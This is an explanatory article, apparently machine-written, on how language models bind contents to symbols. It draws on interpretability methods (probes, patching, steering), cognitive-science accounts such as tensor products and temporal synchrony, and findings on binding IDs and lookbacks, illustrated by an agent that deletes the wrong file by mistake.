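# How language models bind contents to symbols, and when binding failures misdirect their actions

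## What binding is and how it can be observed inside a language model

Binding is the representation of which items belong together, such as which colour goes with which box or which name goes with which job. A language model needs it whenever a text mentions two or more things of the same kind. Suppose an agent (a language model that can issue commands to other software) reads that file A holds the draft of a contract and file B holds the final version. The user tells it to delete the draft, but it deletes file B instead.

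The agent may well have registered everything the text mentioned, but it also needs to know which file holds which content. A list containing "A", "B", "draft" and "final" is the same whether A holds the draft or B does, yet the two cases require deleting different files. A system that kept only the list would have to act the same way in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. With eight files and eight contents, the same list fits 40,320 possible pairings.

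Psychologists studied this problem in people long before language models existed. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied it in language models in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. In a similar example from that paper, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model needs two kinds of knowledge. It learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and this knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training fixed. The link between Bob and Thailand is true only in this text, so the model must hold it in its activations, the temporary vectors it computes as it processes the text. The model must also use its activations to track which of the two files holds the draft, because training could not have taught it that.

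### From a sentence to a deletion

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at every token. This vector starts out as a code for the token itself, and each layer of the model then adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write one layer's work as two additions:

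h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors before the layer, Attn for attention, and MLP for a small network that works on each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it, information written by an early layer can persist until a much later layer uses it.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every token. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant to that token, the key encodes what kind of information the token contains, and the value is the content the head copies when a query matches the key. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and converts the match scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the values and adds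 the result to the current token's residual stream.

Two such steps are enough for a simple lookup. The sequence "red green blue red green", for example, should continue with "blue". In a two-layer model that Barez and colleagues describe, a head in the first layer copies information about each token onto the next, so the vector at "blue" carries a trace of "green". When the model reaches the second "green", a head in the second layer matches that trace, finds "blue" and raises its probability of coming next. A model could handle the files similarly, by copying a trace of "A" onto "draft" while processing the first sentence, then later searching for "draft" and collecting the trace. Larger models have more complicated mechanisms, so this only illustrates how a transformer could store and retrieve a pairing.

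At the last token, the model turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It picks the next token from those with high scores, then repeats the process. An agent writes its commands the same way. Once it has written "delete file", which file it deletes depends on whether "A" or "B" gets the higher score.

### Probes, patching and steering

The deletion shows that B won but explains very little about why. To find out, researchers use three methods that work directly on the vectors.

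A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. For the files, one could write several hundred variants of the story, record the vector at the last token of each, label it with the correct file, and train the classifier on some of the variants. If it then predicts the correct file for the others, the information is present in the vector. Barez and colleagues stress that the model may still not use this information, because a vector can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the vector may hold it in a form the probe cannot decode. A very flexible probe may also learn to compute the answer instead of reading it from the vector. Researchers usually check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how much better it does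 on the real ones.

A probe for binding could also score well by detecting only which file the text mentioned last. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, guarded against this by keeping a list of eight pairs fixed and changing only the item that the question was about. A probe that detected only which words were present, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. Across 16 open models of 410 million to 14 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy was on average 0.371 above that baseline of 0.125, though there was no gain in the smallest model. The equivalent test for the files is to keep both statements and ask first for the draft and then for the final version. The probe's answer should change from A to B.

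Patching changes something inside the model and looks at the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it with two landmarks in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one of the vectors with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that vector carried information about the landmark. The result doesn't show whether the vector carried anything else, because the two prompts differ only in the landmark.

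The second prompt therefore determines what a patch can show. To study the binding of files, the second prompt should contain the same names and contents, with the pairings swapped. The location of the patch also matters. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a patching experiment with sentences about a linguist and an actor, in which the model had to repeat the subject of the first sentence. Patching was effective at the subject word in early layers and at the last token in late layers. A late patch at the last token may transplant a finished answer and show nothing about the pairing the model used to derive it.

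The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying a vector from a correct run into a faulty one tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the faulty run into the correct one tests whether the original vector was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the right answer alone, breaking one changes nothing. If both are needed, restoring one is not enough. Some models also have backup components that partly take over when a researcher disables the main one, which makes the main one look less important than it is. Either test's result holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher compared.

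Steering adds a chosen direction to a vector. A common method is to take the average vector over many runs of one kind, subtract the average over runs of another kind, and add the difference, scaled up or down, during a new run. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies this to binding. Each prompt lists two pairs and then asks about a member of one. The experimenters subtract the average vector for questions about that pair, add the average for questions about the other pair, and count how often the answer flips to the other pair's attribute. They test on names that were not used to compute the averages, so a flip cannot come from a direction specific to one name. Successful steering is good evidence that a direction influences the output, but weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the added vector may affect several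 things at once or trigger a computation that the model does not ordinarily use.

Probes and interventions can give different results, so neither can replace the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the vectors at the objects with high accuracy, but patching those vectors no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patches changed the prediction even though probes found little there. All these methods also need access to the model's internal vectors, which companies rarely give outsiders for commercial models, so most of what researchers know about binding comes from open models.

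### Five explanations for one wrong deletion

At least five different faults could have cost the user the final contract, and they call for different repairs.

The agent may have lacked the information, perhaps because the sentence about the two files lay outside the stretch of text that the model could take in, or because a tool failed to return it. Missing knowledge can be established by checking the exact text that the model received before it acted. If the pairing was in that text, the explanation fails. Stating the pairing again to see whether the error goes away can mislead, because repetition can also help a model that already had the information. Ravulapalli and colleagues took prompts that already contained the pairing and inserted a probe's reading of it just before the question. Accuracy rose by 0.205 on average over six models.

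The agent may instead have matched both files to their contents correctly but taken "the draft" to mean B. This could happen if the final contract was still unsigned and the emails about it kept calling it "the draft agreement". In a reference failure, the model has not determined which thing in the world a name or description refers to. It would correctly describe what each file contains, but still name B when asked which one the user wants to delete. Rewording the request so that it has only one reading, without naming the file, should fix the error. Naming the file would be a weaker test, because the model would also no longer have to look up which file matches the description.

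A false belief about the environment can produce the same deletion. "Belief" here need only mean a representation that guides the output. Suppose the agent issued a command to swap the two file names, the command failed without an error message, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. Deleting B would have been correct if the swap had succeeded, as the model believed it had. Such a mistake can be recognized because it is consistent and has a source. The model will also open B when the user asks for changes to the draft, and the log will contain the event that led to the mistake. Comparing the log with the actual state of the disk shows where they first differ.

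Suppose the text paired "draft" with file A, the request had only one reading, and the disk matched the text. If the model still bound "draft" to B, or bound it to A but then retrieved B when it had to name the file, the error is a binding failure. The model's behaviour can hint at this, because the wrong answer is another item from the same context rather than a file nobody mentioned, and the error should become rarer when there are fewer files to distinguish. There is better evidence inside the model if, in the failed run, a probe that has passed the changed-question check decodes B, and an intervention that swaps the pairings changes which file the model names.

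In a readout failure, the probe decodes A, which reflects the correct pairing, but the model follows another pairing and writes "B". Ravulapalli and colleagues found this in some of the wrong answers of small open models. The evidence for a readout failure is stronger if steering the vector towards A also changes the output to "A", and steering it in a random direction by the same amount does not.

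### Where binding failure shades into readout failure

Binding failures are hard to distinguish from readout failures in practice, partly because a model can represent a pairing correctly in one place and wrongly in another. The vector at the word "draft" may carry the right trace of A, while the vector at the last token points to B after a faulty lookup. Researchers studying the same run will then conclude that the model had the pairing but did not use it if they probe the first vector, or that it retrieved the wrong pairing if they probe the second.

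It is also unclear how much a correct probe proves when the model's output is wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a small counterexample that also applies to the files. Suppose the score of "B" is always 0, and the score of "A" is −1 when A holds the draft and −2 when B does. This model always names B, so it is wrong whenever A holds the draft. A probe on its internal state could still be right every time. But the score of "A" also distinguishes the two cases, so no information was lost on the way to the output. The model is wrong because the score of "A" is below that of "B" even when A holds the draft, and the probe's success does not show which step of the computation made it too low.

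Papers differ in how they distinguish binding failures from readout failures. In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers of 6,000 to 10,000 parameters to report the colour or shape of one of two objects. In some of them, the right answer stayed decodable while the output depended more on the wrong object than on the right one. Ootani calls this "systematic mis-binding", but it is a readout failure under the definitions applied to the files. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio, 2026) studies facts that models recall from training. It avoids the word "binding" and separates "read", whether the answer is decodable from the intermediate vectors, from "write", whether the final step ranks it first.

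The distinction is even harder to make for agents at work, because their logs usually contain text and commands but no internal vectors. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite data on coding agents trying to repair software. In 27% of the failed attempts, the agent opened a file that needed a change but never edited it. This resembles a correct pairing that did not reach the output, but a bad plan or lack of time could equally explain it. Ravulapalli and Chadha state that their binding experiments do not establish a causal link to these failures.

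## How cognitive science explained binding and its errors

Psychologists who study binding in people usually have only answers and mistakes to work from, like someone reading an agent's log. They cannot edit a participant's internal representations as researchers can edit a model's. Some theorists therefore asked what kind of machine could keep pairings separate, while experimenters created conditions in which people mix them up and looked for patterns in the errors.

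### Who loves whom

The theoretical question became prominent through a dispute about neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued against connectionism, the attempt to explain thought with networks of simple units. Each unit adds up the activity it receives through weighted connections and passes on a single number. They defended the "classical" view that thinking operates on symbols that combine into larger expressions, as words combine into sentences.

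They start from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they call systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book could know how to say one of these sentences but not the other, whereas no native speaker has gaps like that. They argue that systematicity arises because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They also expected that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

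A network therefore needs some way to represent the arrangement, and having one unit for each person in a role and one for each action is not enough. Suppose one unit represents John as the agent of an action, another represents Mary as its target, and a third represents loving. Activating all three represents "John loves Mary". Adding "Bill hates Sally" activates three more. The same six units would be active if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary, so their activity doesn't distinguish the two situations, which is the same problem as with the two files.

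The network could instead have a unit for every complete combination, such as "John as the one who loves Mary". With 1,000 people and 100 verbs, the simplest sentences would already require 100 million units. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. Even with enough units, systematicity would remain unexplained, since the unit for "John loves Mary" would have nothing in common with the unit for "Mary loves John".

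A related argument says that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland objected that people cannot even follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people run out of memory in such cases, and that they easily understand other sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. The same reply applies when an agent deletes the wrong file. A system can have a general way of binding and still make mistakes when it has to hold too much at once, so deleting the wrong one of eight files does not show that the agent lacks the ability.

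Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a classical symbol system, just as electronic circuits do. But they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware. Their opponents had to find a way for networks to bind without merely copying the classical method.

### Addresses and slots

The classical solution is the one ordinary computers use. They keep contents at numbered locations, and a pointer is a stored location number, or address. If the entry for "draft" contains the address 4017, the program follows the pointer to that location and finds file A, a step called dereferencing. A second draft gets its own location, so the two never merge. Similar drafts don't get confused either, because reading address 4017 returns exactly what is there even if address 4018 holds an almost identical text.

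The links in a connectionist network cannot do this job. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a link means only that one unit "sends activation to" another. Shastri and Ajjanagadde, connectionists themselves, accepted this restriction in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning* (1990). They wrote that a unit's output is a single number of limited precision and cannot encode an address.

Many networks used slots instead. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups of input units: one for the letter being pronounced and three for the letters on each side. Each group had one unit per letter of the alphabet. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes such groups as registers, like the fixed storage locations in a processor. The letter "e" can fill two slots at once without confusion,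 but a network with seven slots can't hold an eighth letter at the same time.

Two later books set out what any solution must do. Ray Jackendoff's *Foundations of Language* (2002) illustrates the "problem of two" with the sentence "The little star's beside a big star". A network that represents a star by switching on one pattern cannot switch it on twice. If "little" and "big" are active as well, the result looks like one star that is both little and big. An agent faces the same problem when files A and B both hold drafts of the same contract and the user wants it to delete the older one. Gary Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) similarly requires a model to represent individuals separately from their kinds, and to apply a rule to a variable whatever its value.

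### Pairs as products

Smolensky began this work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method represents each pair as two vectors, a "filler" for the content and a "role" for the thing it belongs to. To bind them, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the products in a grid, called the tensor product and written f ⊗ r. To hold several pairs, it adds their grids.

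A small case shows how this works. Let file A be the role r1 = (1, 0) and file B the role r2 = (0, 1). Let the draft be the filler f1 = (2, 1) and the final version f2 = (1, 2). With a slash between the two rows of each grid, the calculation is:

f1 ⊗ r1 = [2 0 / 1 0]

f2 ⊗ r2 = [0 1 / 0 2]

sum = [2 1 / 1 2]

If file A held the final version and file B the draft, the sum would be [1 2 / 2 1]. The same files and versions would then give a different grid, so the grid shows which file holds which content.

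To find out what file A holds, the network multiplies each row by r1, number by number, and adds up the products. The first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. The result is (2, 1), the draft. In general, this step returns

f1 (r1 · r1) + f2 (r2 · r1)

where the dot product r2 · r1 measures how far the two roles overlap. Here r1 · r1 is 1 and r2 · r1 is 0, so the final version disappears.

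If file B's role changes to r2 = (0.6, 0.8), it keeps the same length but overlaps with r1, and their dot product is 0.6. The sum becomes [2.6 0.8 / 2.2 1.6], and the same retrieval step returns (2.6, 2.2), which is f1 + 0.6 f2, or the draft plus 60% of the final version. Smolensky calls the 0.6 the intrusion of one role into the other and proves that, for roles of equal length, it is the cosine of the angle between them. This is a simple form of interference. The network stored both pairs correctly, but the cue for file A also partly matches file B.

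Whether the contamination causes an error depends on the next step, in which the network has to decide which filler the result most resembles. If it compares them by dot product, the draft scores 7.4 and the final version 7.0. The answer is still right, but the margin has fallen from 1 to 0.4, so a smaller disturbance is enough to reverse it. For two fillers of equal length, with c for the overlap between roles of length 1, the margin is

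(1 − c)(f1 · f1 − f1 · f2)

It shrinks when the roles are more alike and also when the fillers are more alike.

The network can avoid the contamination by retrieving with a different vector, (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with r1 and 0 with r2. Applying it to the contaminated grid returns exactly (2, 1). Smolensky proves that such a vector exists whenever no role is a weighted sum of the others. However, the network has to compute this vector, which is a quarter longer than r1 and so amplifies random noise by a quarter. With only two numbers per role, a third file would make exact retrieval impossible, because any third role vector is a weighted sum of the first two.

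This also complicates the use of probes. A probe could learn the vector (1, −0.75) and decode the draft perfectly from a grid that the network itself reads with r1. The probe would then be right even when the network, with a little added noise, retrieved the final version instead.

Retrieval with r1 closely resembles attention in a transformer. The roles correspond to keys, the fillers to values and the cue to a query. The main difference is that a transformer first converts the scores into weights. Scores of 1 and 0.6 become weights of about 60% and 40%, but if the model first multiplies both scores by ten, the weights become 98% and 2%. A transformer can therefore suppress much of the interference, provided its cues differ enough for the right one to score highest.

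Tensor products do not automatically solve the problem of two. If both files hold a draft, the network can still retrieve the contents of each file, but a search for the draft's location returns r1 + r2, a blend of the two files. The method also keeps pairs apart only if their roles distinguish them. In Smolensky's example with pairs of letters, if the roles are "first" and "second", the sum for "ab" and "cd" is identical to the sum for "ad" and "cb", which is the confusion Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Roles such as "comes before b" and "comes before d" prevent this confusion, but they fail when the same letter occurs twice in the same surroundings.

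### Pairs as shared timing

Shastri and Ajjanagadde proposed that units belong together when they fire at the same moment. They wanted to explain how people draw simple conclusions from a story within a few hundred milliseconds, which is too little time to build new connections for every fact. Their network, developed further in a 1993 journal article, represents "John gave Mary a book" with units for John, Mary and the book, and units for the giver, the recipient and the object. In each repeating cycle, the units for John and the giver fire together, then those for Mary and the recipient, then those for the book and the object.

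Without the timing, the network would mix up facts. If it also represented "Susan bought a car" just by activating the right units, it could produce what Shastri and Ajjanagadde call a "ghost fact", that Susan gave John the car. Timing also lets the network reason. The rule that people own what others give them is a connection from the recipient unit to the owner unit. This connection makes the owner unit fire in time with Mary, so the network infers that Mary owns the book. Another connection lets it infer that she can sell the book.

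The scheme limits how many things the network can hold at once. With a cycle of about 10 milliseconds and pulses of about 1 millisecond, ten moments fit into one cycle. The timing of real neurons drifts, so Shastri and Ajjanagadde put the practical limit at about seven things. Above seven, pulses start to overlap and pairings mix, and near ten the confusion becomes severe. The limit applies to things, not pairings, since Mary can be recipient, owner and potential seller in the same moment of the cycle.

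This network also had trouble with the problem of two. Suppose John gives Mary a book and Mary gives John a car. The giver unit would have to fire with both people, and so would the recipient unit, which leaves no record of who gave what. The original system could not hold two new facts about the same kind of event at once, so Mani and Shastri extended it to do so in *A Connectionist Solution to the Multiple Instantiation Problem using Temporal Synchrony*.

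Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, built a model of analogy called LISA on a similar idea. To see that an atom is like the solar system, a person has to match the sun with the nucleus, even though the two look nothing alike. LISA represents people, things and relations as patterns spread over many units. According to *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally Plausible Cognitive Architecture*, it joins these patterns into facts by making them fire in synchrony. Hummel and Holyoak count the model's limited capacity in its favour because human reasoning has similar limits. They also cite experiments in which people found analogies harder when similar characters had different roles in the two stories being compared, as when a dog chases a cat in one and a cat chases a dog in the other.

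A match with human limits is only modest evidence for synchrony, because overlapping tensor products also get worse as the number of pairs grows. Shastri and Ajjanagadde pointed to rhythmic firing in the brain's processing of sensation and movement, but did not claim that the brain stores facts and rules this way. An ordinary transformer has no such rhythm, but it can do something comparable by attaching the same arbitrary tag to both members of a pair. The binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt reported in language models are such tags.

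### When people put the wrong things together

In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, Treisman and Schmidt (1982) started from evidence that the visual system first analyses features such as colour and shape separately. On their theory, people must attend to one object at a time to join its features correctly. If a display disappears too quickly, or another task takes up their attention, they may see an "illusory conjunction", a mistaken pairing of features such as a green rose where there was a red rose with green leaves.

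*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes an experiment in which Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed participants four coloured shapes with a black digit on each side. The shapes were circles or triangles, large or small, filled or hollow, and each had its own colour. Participants had to report the digits first, which forced them to spread their attention over the whole display. A marker then indicated where one of the shapes had been, and they described that shape. Treisman and Schmidt compared conjunction errors, in which participants reported a feature from another shape in the display, with feature errors, in which they reported a feature that was not in the display. Conjunction errors were more frequent, but the difference vanished in a further experiment without the digit task.

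Some guesses will match another item in the display by luck, so errors that match another item must be compared with errors that match nothing in the display. Henderson and McClelland worked out the correction for displays with two coloured letters and four possible colours. A participant who guesses will name the right colour a quarter of the time, the other letter's colour a quarter of the time, and an absent colour half the time. Guessing alone should therefore produce half as many errors that use the other letter's colour as errors that use an absent one. If someone names an absent colour 12 times and the other letter's colour 20 times, guessing accounts for about 6 of those 20 but not the other 14.

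Other researchers doubted that attention was responsible. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the conditions with and without the digit task also differed in how long participants saw the display, how certain they were of the location, and how soon they could report. Henderson and McClelland add that many illusory conjunctions between neighbouring items may come from crowding, the difficulty of recognising something in peripheral vision when other things are close to it. In one earlier experiment, such errors were as common when the display lasted 15 seconds, which gave participants plenty of time to attend to each item, as when it lasted 150 milliseconds.

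Crowding cannot explain errors between items that are far apart, which occur under narrower conditions. Henderson and McClelland studied these errors by showing participants two digits, a target letter and, on the opposite side of the display from the target, a distractor that was always an "O". In their first experiment, with 18 participants, the position of the "O" hardly mattered. Participants most often reported the colour of the "O" as the target's when the target was just inside the position of a nearby digit. Henderson and McClelland conclude that attention to the digit interferes with perception of the target, and that colour information from elsewhere then replaces what is missing. If so, some apparent exchanges of colour begin with a weak record of the correct pairing, and the other item only supplies a replacement.

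They also varied the order of the reports, since participants might see the letter correctly but forget its colour while naming the digits. When participants reported the letter first, the illusory conjunctions disappeared. But knowing the order in advance could also have changed what participants paid attention to, so in another experiment they learned the order only after the display had gone. Reporting the letter first then reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, so delay causes only some of the errors.

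People make similar mistakes with things they hold in memory. Paul Bays, Raquel Catalao and Masud Husain examined this in 2009 with arrays of up to six coloured squares. After the squares disappeared, a cue marked one of the locations, and participants picked the colour they remembered there from a colour wheel. Bays and colleagues divided the answers into those near the correct colour, those spread evenly round the wheel, and those near the colour of another square. Many answers far from the correct colour, which earlier analyses had treated as random guesses, belonged to the last group, and that group's share rose with the number of squares. Such answers, now known as swap errors, show that a person can remember a colour well and still assign it to the wrong place.

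In everyday life, people also carry out the right action on the wrong object. In one example from Donald Norman's 1981 classification of action slips, someone meant to put the lid on a sugar bowl but put it on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Norman calls this a description error. The person intended the right thing, but their internal description of the target was too vague to exclude the cup. In the tensor example, a vague description would be a cue such as (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps with both files. Even with the original, distinct roles, it would return 0.8 f1 + 0.6 f2. The error would come from the cue, since the stored pairs and their labels would be correct.

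Other slips in Norman's collection do not involve binding. One person counting pages continued from "ten" with "jack, queen, king". The wrong words came from a well-practised sequence, not from anything else on the desk.

### What to look for in the wrong answers

If an agent confuses pairings, its wrong answers should usually be other items from the same context. Suppose a folder contains 100 files and the text describes eight of them. If binding failures caused the agent's errors, nearly all of its wrong choices would be among the other seven files in the text, compared with about 7% if it chose at random from the whole folder.

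An agent that remembers which files the text described but has forgotten every pairing would also choose among those eight. So an excess of swap errors rules out blind guessing but not informed guessing. The distribution of the errors can help separate informed guessing from interference. Wrong guesses should be spread evenly over the other seven files, whereas interference should produce more errors on the files that most resemble the right one.

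Errors should become more common as the items become more alike, since overlap between roles or between fillers narrows the margin between the right answer and the wrong ones. To test this, one could keep the number of files fixed and replace names like "contract_1" and "contract_2" with more distinct ones. The user's request must fit only one file throughout, because if similar files made it ambiguous, a reference failure could produce the same result.

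Errors should also increase with load. If the roles all overlap equally and the fillers do not overlap, adding files adds rivals without changing the right answer's margin over each one. If each rival had an independent 2% chance of beating the right answer, the error rate would be 2% with one rival and about 13% with seven. It would rise faster if the model ran out of clearly different roles. Longer lists also make the text longer, so a fair test pads the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences to match the length.

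A readout failure can also produce all of these signs. If the model has retrieved the correct file internally but its last layers assign a higher probability to another, that other file will probably come from the context too, because the text has made all the described files likely candidates. More files mean more competitors at this stage, and similar file names can cause errors in the final choice, for instance when they begin with the same tokens. Errors that increase when the files' contents are similar are somewhat better evidence of a binding failure, because the final choice is between names, but only if the model has finished the lookup by then.

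Asking about both files provides more information. If the model has exchanged the pairings, it will name B for the draft and A for the final version, getting both wrong. If its output favours B, it will name B both times and be right only about the final version. Interference would make it right about each file most of the time, with occasional swaps in either direction. But random disturbances in the last layers would give the same pattern even if the lookup had worked. A researcher has to examine the model's internal vectors to distinguish these last two cases.

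## Recalling facts about a few people or objects

Feng and Steinhardt studied the internals of language models using one of the smallest tasks that require binding. Each text says that two people live in two different countries, as in the earlier example of Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and the model has to complete a sentence about the city where one of them lives. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, an open model with about 30 billion parameters.

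"How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" proposes that the model attaches the same abstract tag, or binding ID, to both members of a pair. When it reads that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, it attaches tag 0 to Alice and France and tag 1 to Bob and Thailand. When a question asks where Bob lives, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag. The tags contain nothing about the people or countries, so the same two tags would work for any two people in any two countries.

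If this is right, only the country and its tag in the vectors at "France" affect the answer. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by overwriting those vectors with ones from another text in which, say, Italy came first. As predicted, the model's answers shifted towards placing Alice in Rome and leaving Bob in Bangkok. They call this property factorizability. When they replaced the vectors for both Alice and France with those for a pair from the other text, the model answered correctly about the new person but gave all the countries nearly equal probabilities when asked about Alice.

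Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model instead pairs each name with the country that stands closest after it. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys in every layer, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. They moved the two names in small steps until the names had swapped positions. The answers hardly changed, although they should have swapped too if position determined the pairing. Moving the countries had a small effect, making a country more probable the later it stood, whichever person the question was about.

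Feng and Steinhardt treat this last effect as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each country's typical score over many questions before comparing the two countries. This makes sense for testing whether the model has the pairing, but it means their success rates measure the pairing better than they measure the model's ordinary output. Nobody applies such a correction to an agent at work, so if two files have nearly equal scores, a preference for the later one could decide which file the agent deletes.

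### Redirecting an answer by addition

Feng and Steinhardt suspected that the model combines a country with its tag by simply adding two vectors. With f for the content and b for the tag, the vectors at the two countries would be:

v(France) = f(France) + b(0)

v(Thailand) = f(Thailand) + b(1)

Nobody can measure b(0) alone, because every vector also includes some content. But averaging over many texts evens out the contents. Feng and Steinhardt took 500 samples and subtracted the average vector of the first country from the average vector of the second, which leaves the difference between the tags:

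Δ = b(1) − b(0)

Adding Δ to the first country and subtracting it from the second exchanges their tags:

f(France) + b(0) + Δ = f(France) + b(1)

f(Thailand) + b(1) − Δ = f(Thailand) + b(0)

The names keep their own tags. A question about Alice still leads the model to search for tag 0, which is now on Thailand, so it should answer "Bangkok".

Before the exchange, the model correctly answered 99% of questions about the first person and 100% about the second. Afterwards, it correctly answered 0% and 3%. The measure compares only the two countries in the text, so a model guessing between them would have scored about 50%. A score near zero means that the model chose the other person's country. Exchanging the names' tags instead had the same effect (0% and 1%). Exchanging both restored the original pairings, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost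 nothing.

The method also worked when two people had the same name. In one variant, a version of Jackendoff's problem of two, Carol from Italy likes one thing and Carol from Japan likes another. Exchanging the tags reversed nearly all the answers here too. In a harder variant, the model had to combine the pairing with another fact, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan. LLaMA-65b was right 73% to 79% of the time before the exchange and 24% to 28% after it, so the model used the altered pairing in its reasoning.

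Tags from one kind of text also work in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from texts with three people and three countries, then inserted tags that they had measured elsewhere. Tags from the same task gave 88% accuracy, where chance is 33%, and tags from sentences about people and fruit gave 80%. Tags from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87%, although these sentences name both people before either country. Tags from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from short biographies gave only 47%. Accuracy may fall partly because the wording affects the tag. According to *Slot Machines* (2026), Feng and Steinhardt showed that "food" receives a partly different vector in "Alice prepares food" than in "Alice consumes food".

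Another experiment, on LLaMA-13b, suggests how binding failures could arise. Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the two pairs' tags, then gave the second pair new tags made by combining the differences they had measured, in various proportions. When the new tag was close to the first pair's tag, accuracy stayed near 50%. When it was far enough away, accuracy recovered, even for mixtures outside the range of the original tags. Smolensky's overlapping roles would produce the same interference. A model could give two files separate tags and still confuse them because the tags were too similar. But Feng and Steinhardt created the similarity here, so the result does not show that ordinary errors arise this way.

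The exchanges worked better in larger models in both the LLaMA and Pythia families. In one multiple-choice format, a 13-billion-parameter model was an exception, storing the letter and its answer together instead of using a separate tag.

### Tags that follow the order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt numbered the tags by the order of the pairs but did not study how a model represents that order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama2-7B lists of seven pairs in the form "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", each followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They recorded the vector at the box's letter in the unfinished sentence and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along one direction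 from the first mentioned to the last. Dai and colleagues call a box's place in this order its ordering ID.

Moving the first box's vector along this direction moved the answer down the list. In one text the boxes held coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, in that order. One step changed the answer from coffee to the stone, two steps changed it to the map, three gave the map again, and four gave the string, skipping the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each ordering ID occupies a range of positions along this direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within the same range or jump over the next one. They found the same direction in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on code.

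Adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of the text moves every box to a later position without changing their order. A box's place along the direction correlated strongly with its order and almost not at all with the length of the filler, so the direction does not simply count tokens.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote the texts to mention the same objects and boxes without relating them, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The ordering IDs of the objects and boxes still corresponded almost as closely as before. This correspondence therefore mostly reflects that both came first or both came second, and contains little information about whether the apple is in the box. A model that relied on this signal alone might pair the second file in an email with the second person, even if the email didn't state who owned each file. Dai and colleagues measured only the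 correlation here, so it is unknown whether the models would have made that mistake.

Ordering IDs are compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position hardly matters. They moved the vectors after the model had computed them, when the tags were already in place. A model can use the order of mention to assign its tags and then ignore position when it matches them.

### From a pointer to a word

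In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps a model takes to get from a tag to an answer, using stories about two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to state what Carla believes the cup contains. Their main results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but they also studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

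The basic operation is called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as Carla's ordering ID. It stores one copy, the address, alongside information that could be useful later, the payload. It moves the other copy, the pointer, to the token where it needs that information. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the payload, much as a program dereferences a pointer.

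The model needs two lookbacks for this story. At the word "coffee", it stores the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup as an address, and the fact that coffee is the second drink as the payload. The question brings the IDs of Carla and the cup to the last token, where the first lookback returns "second drink". The second lookback uses this result as a pointer to the word "coffee".

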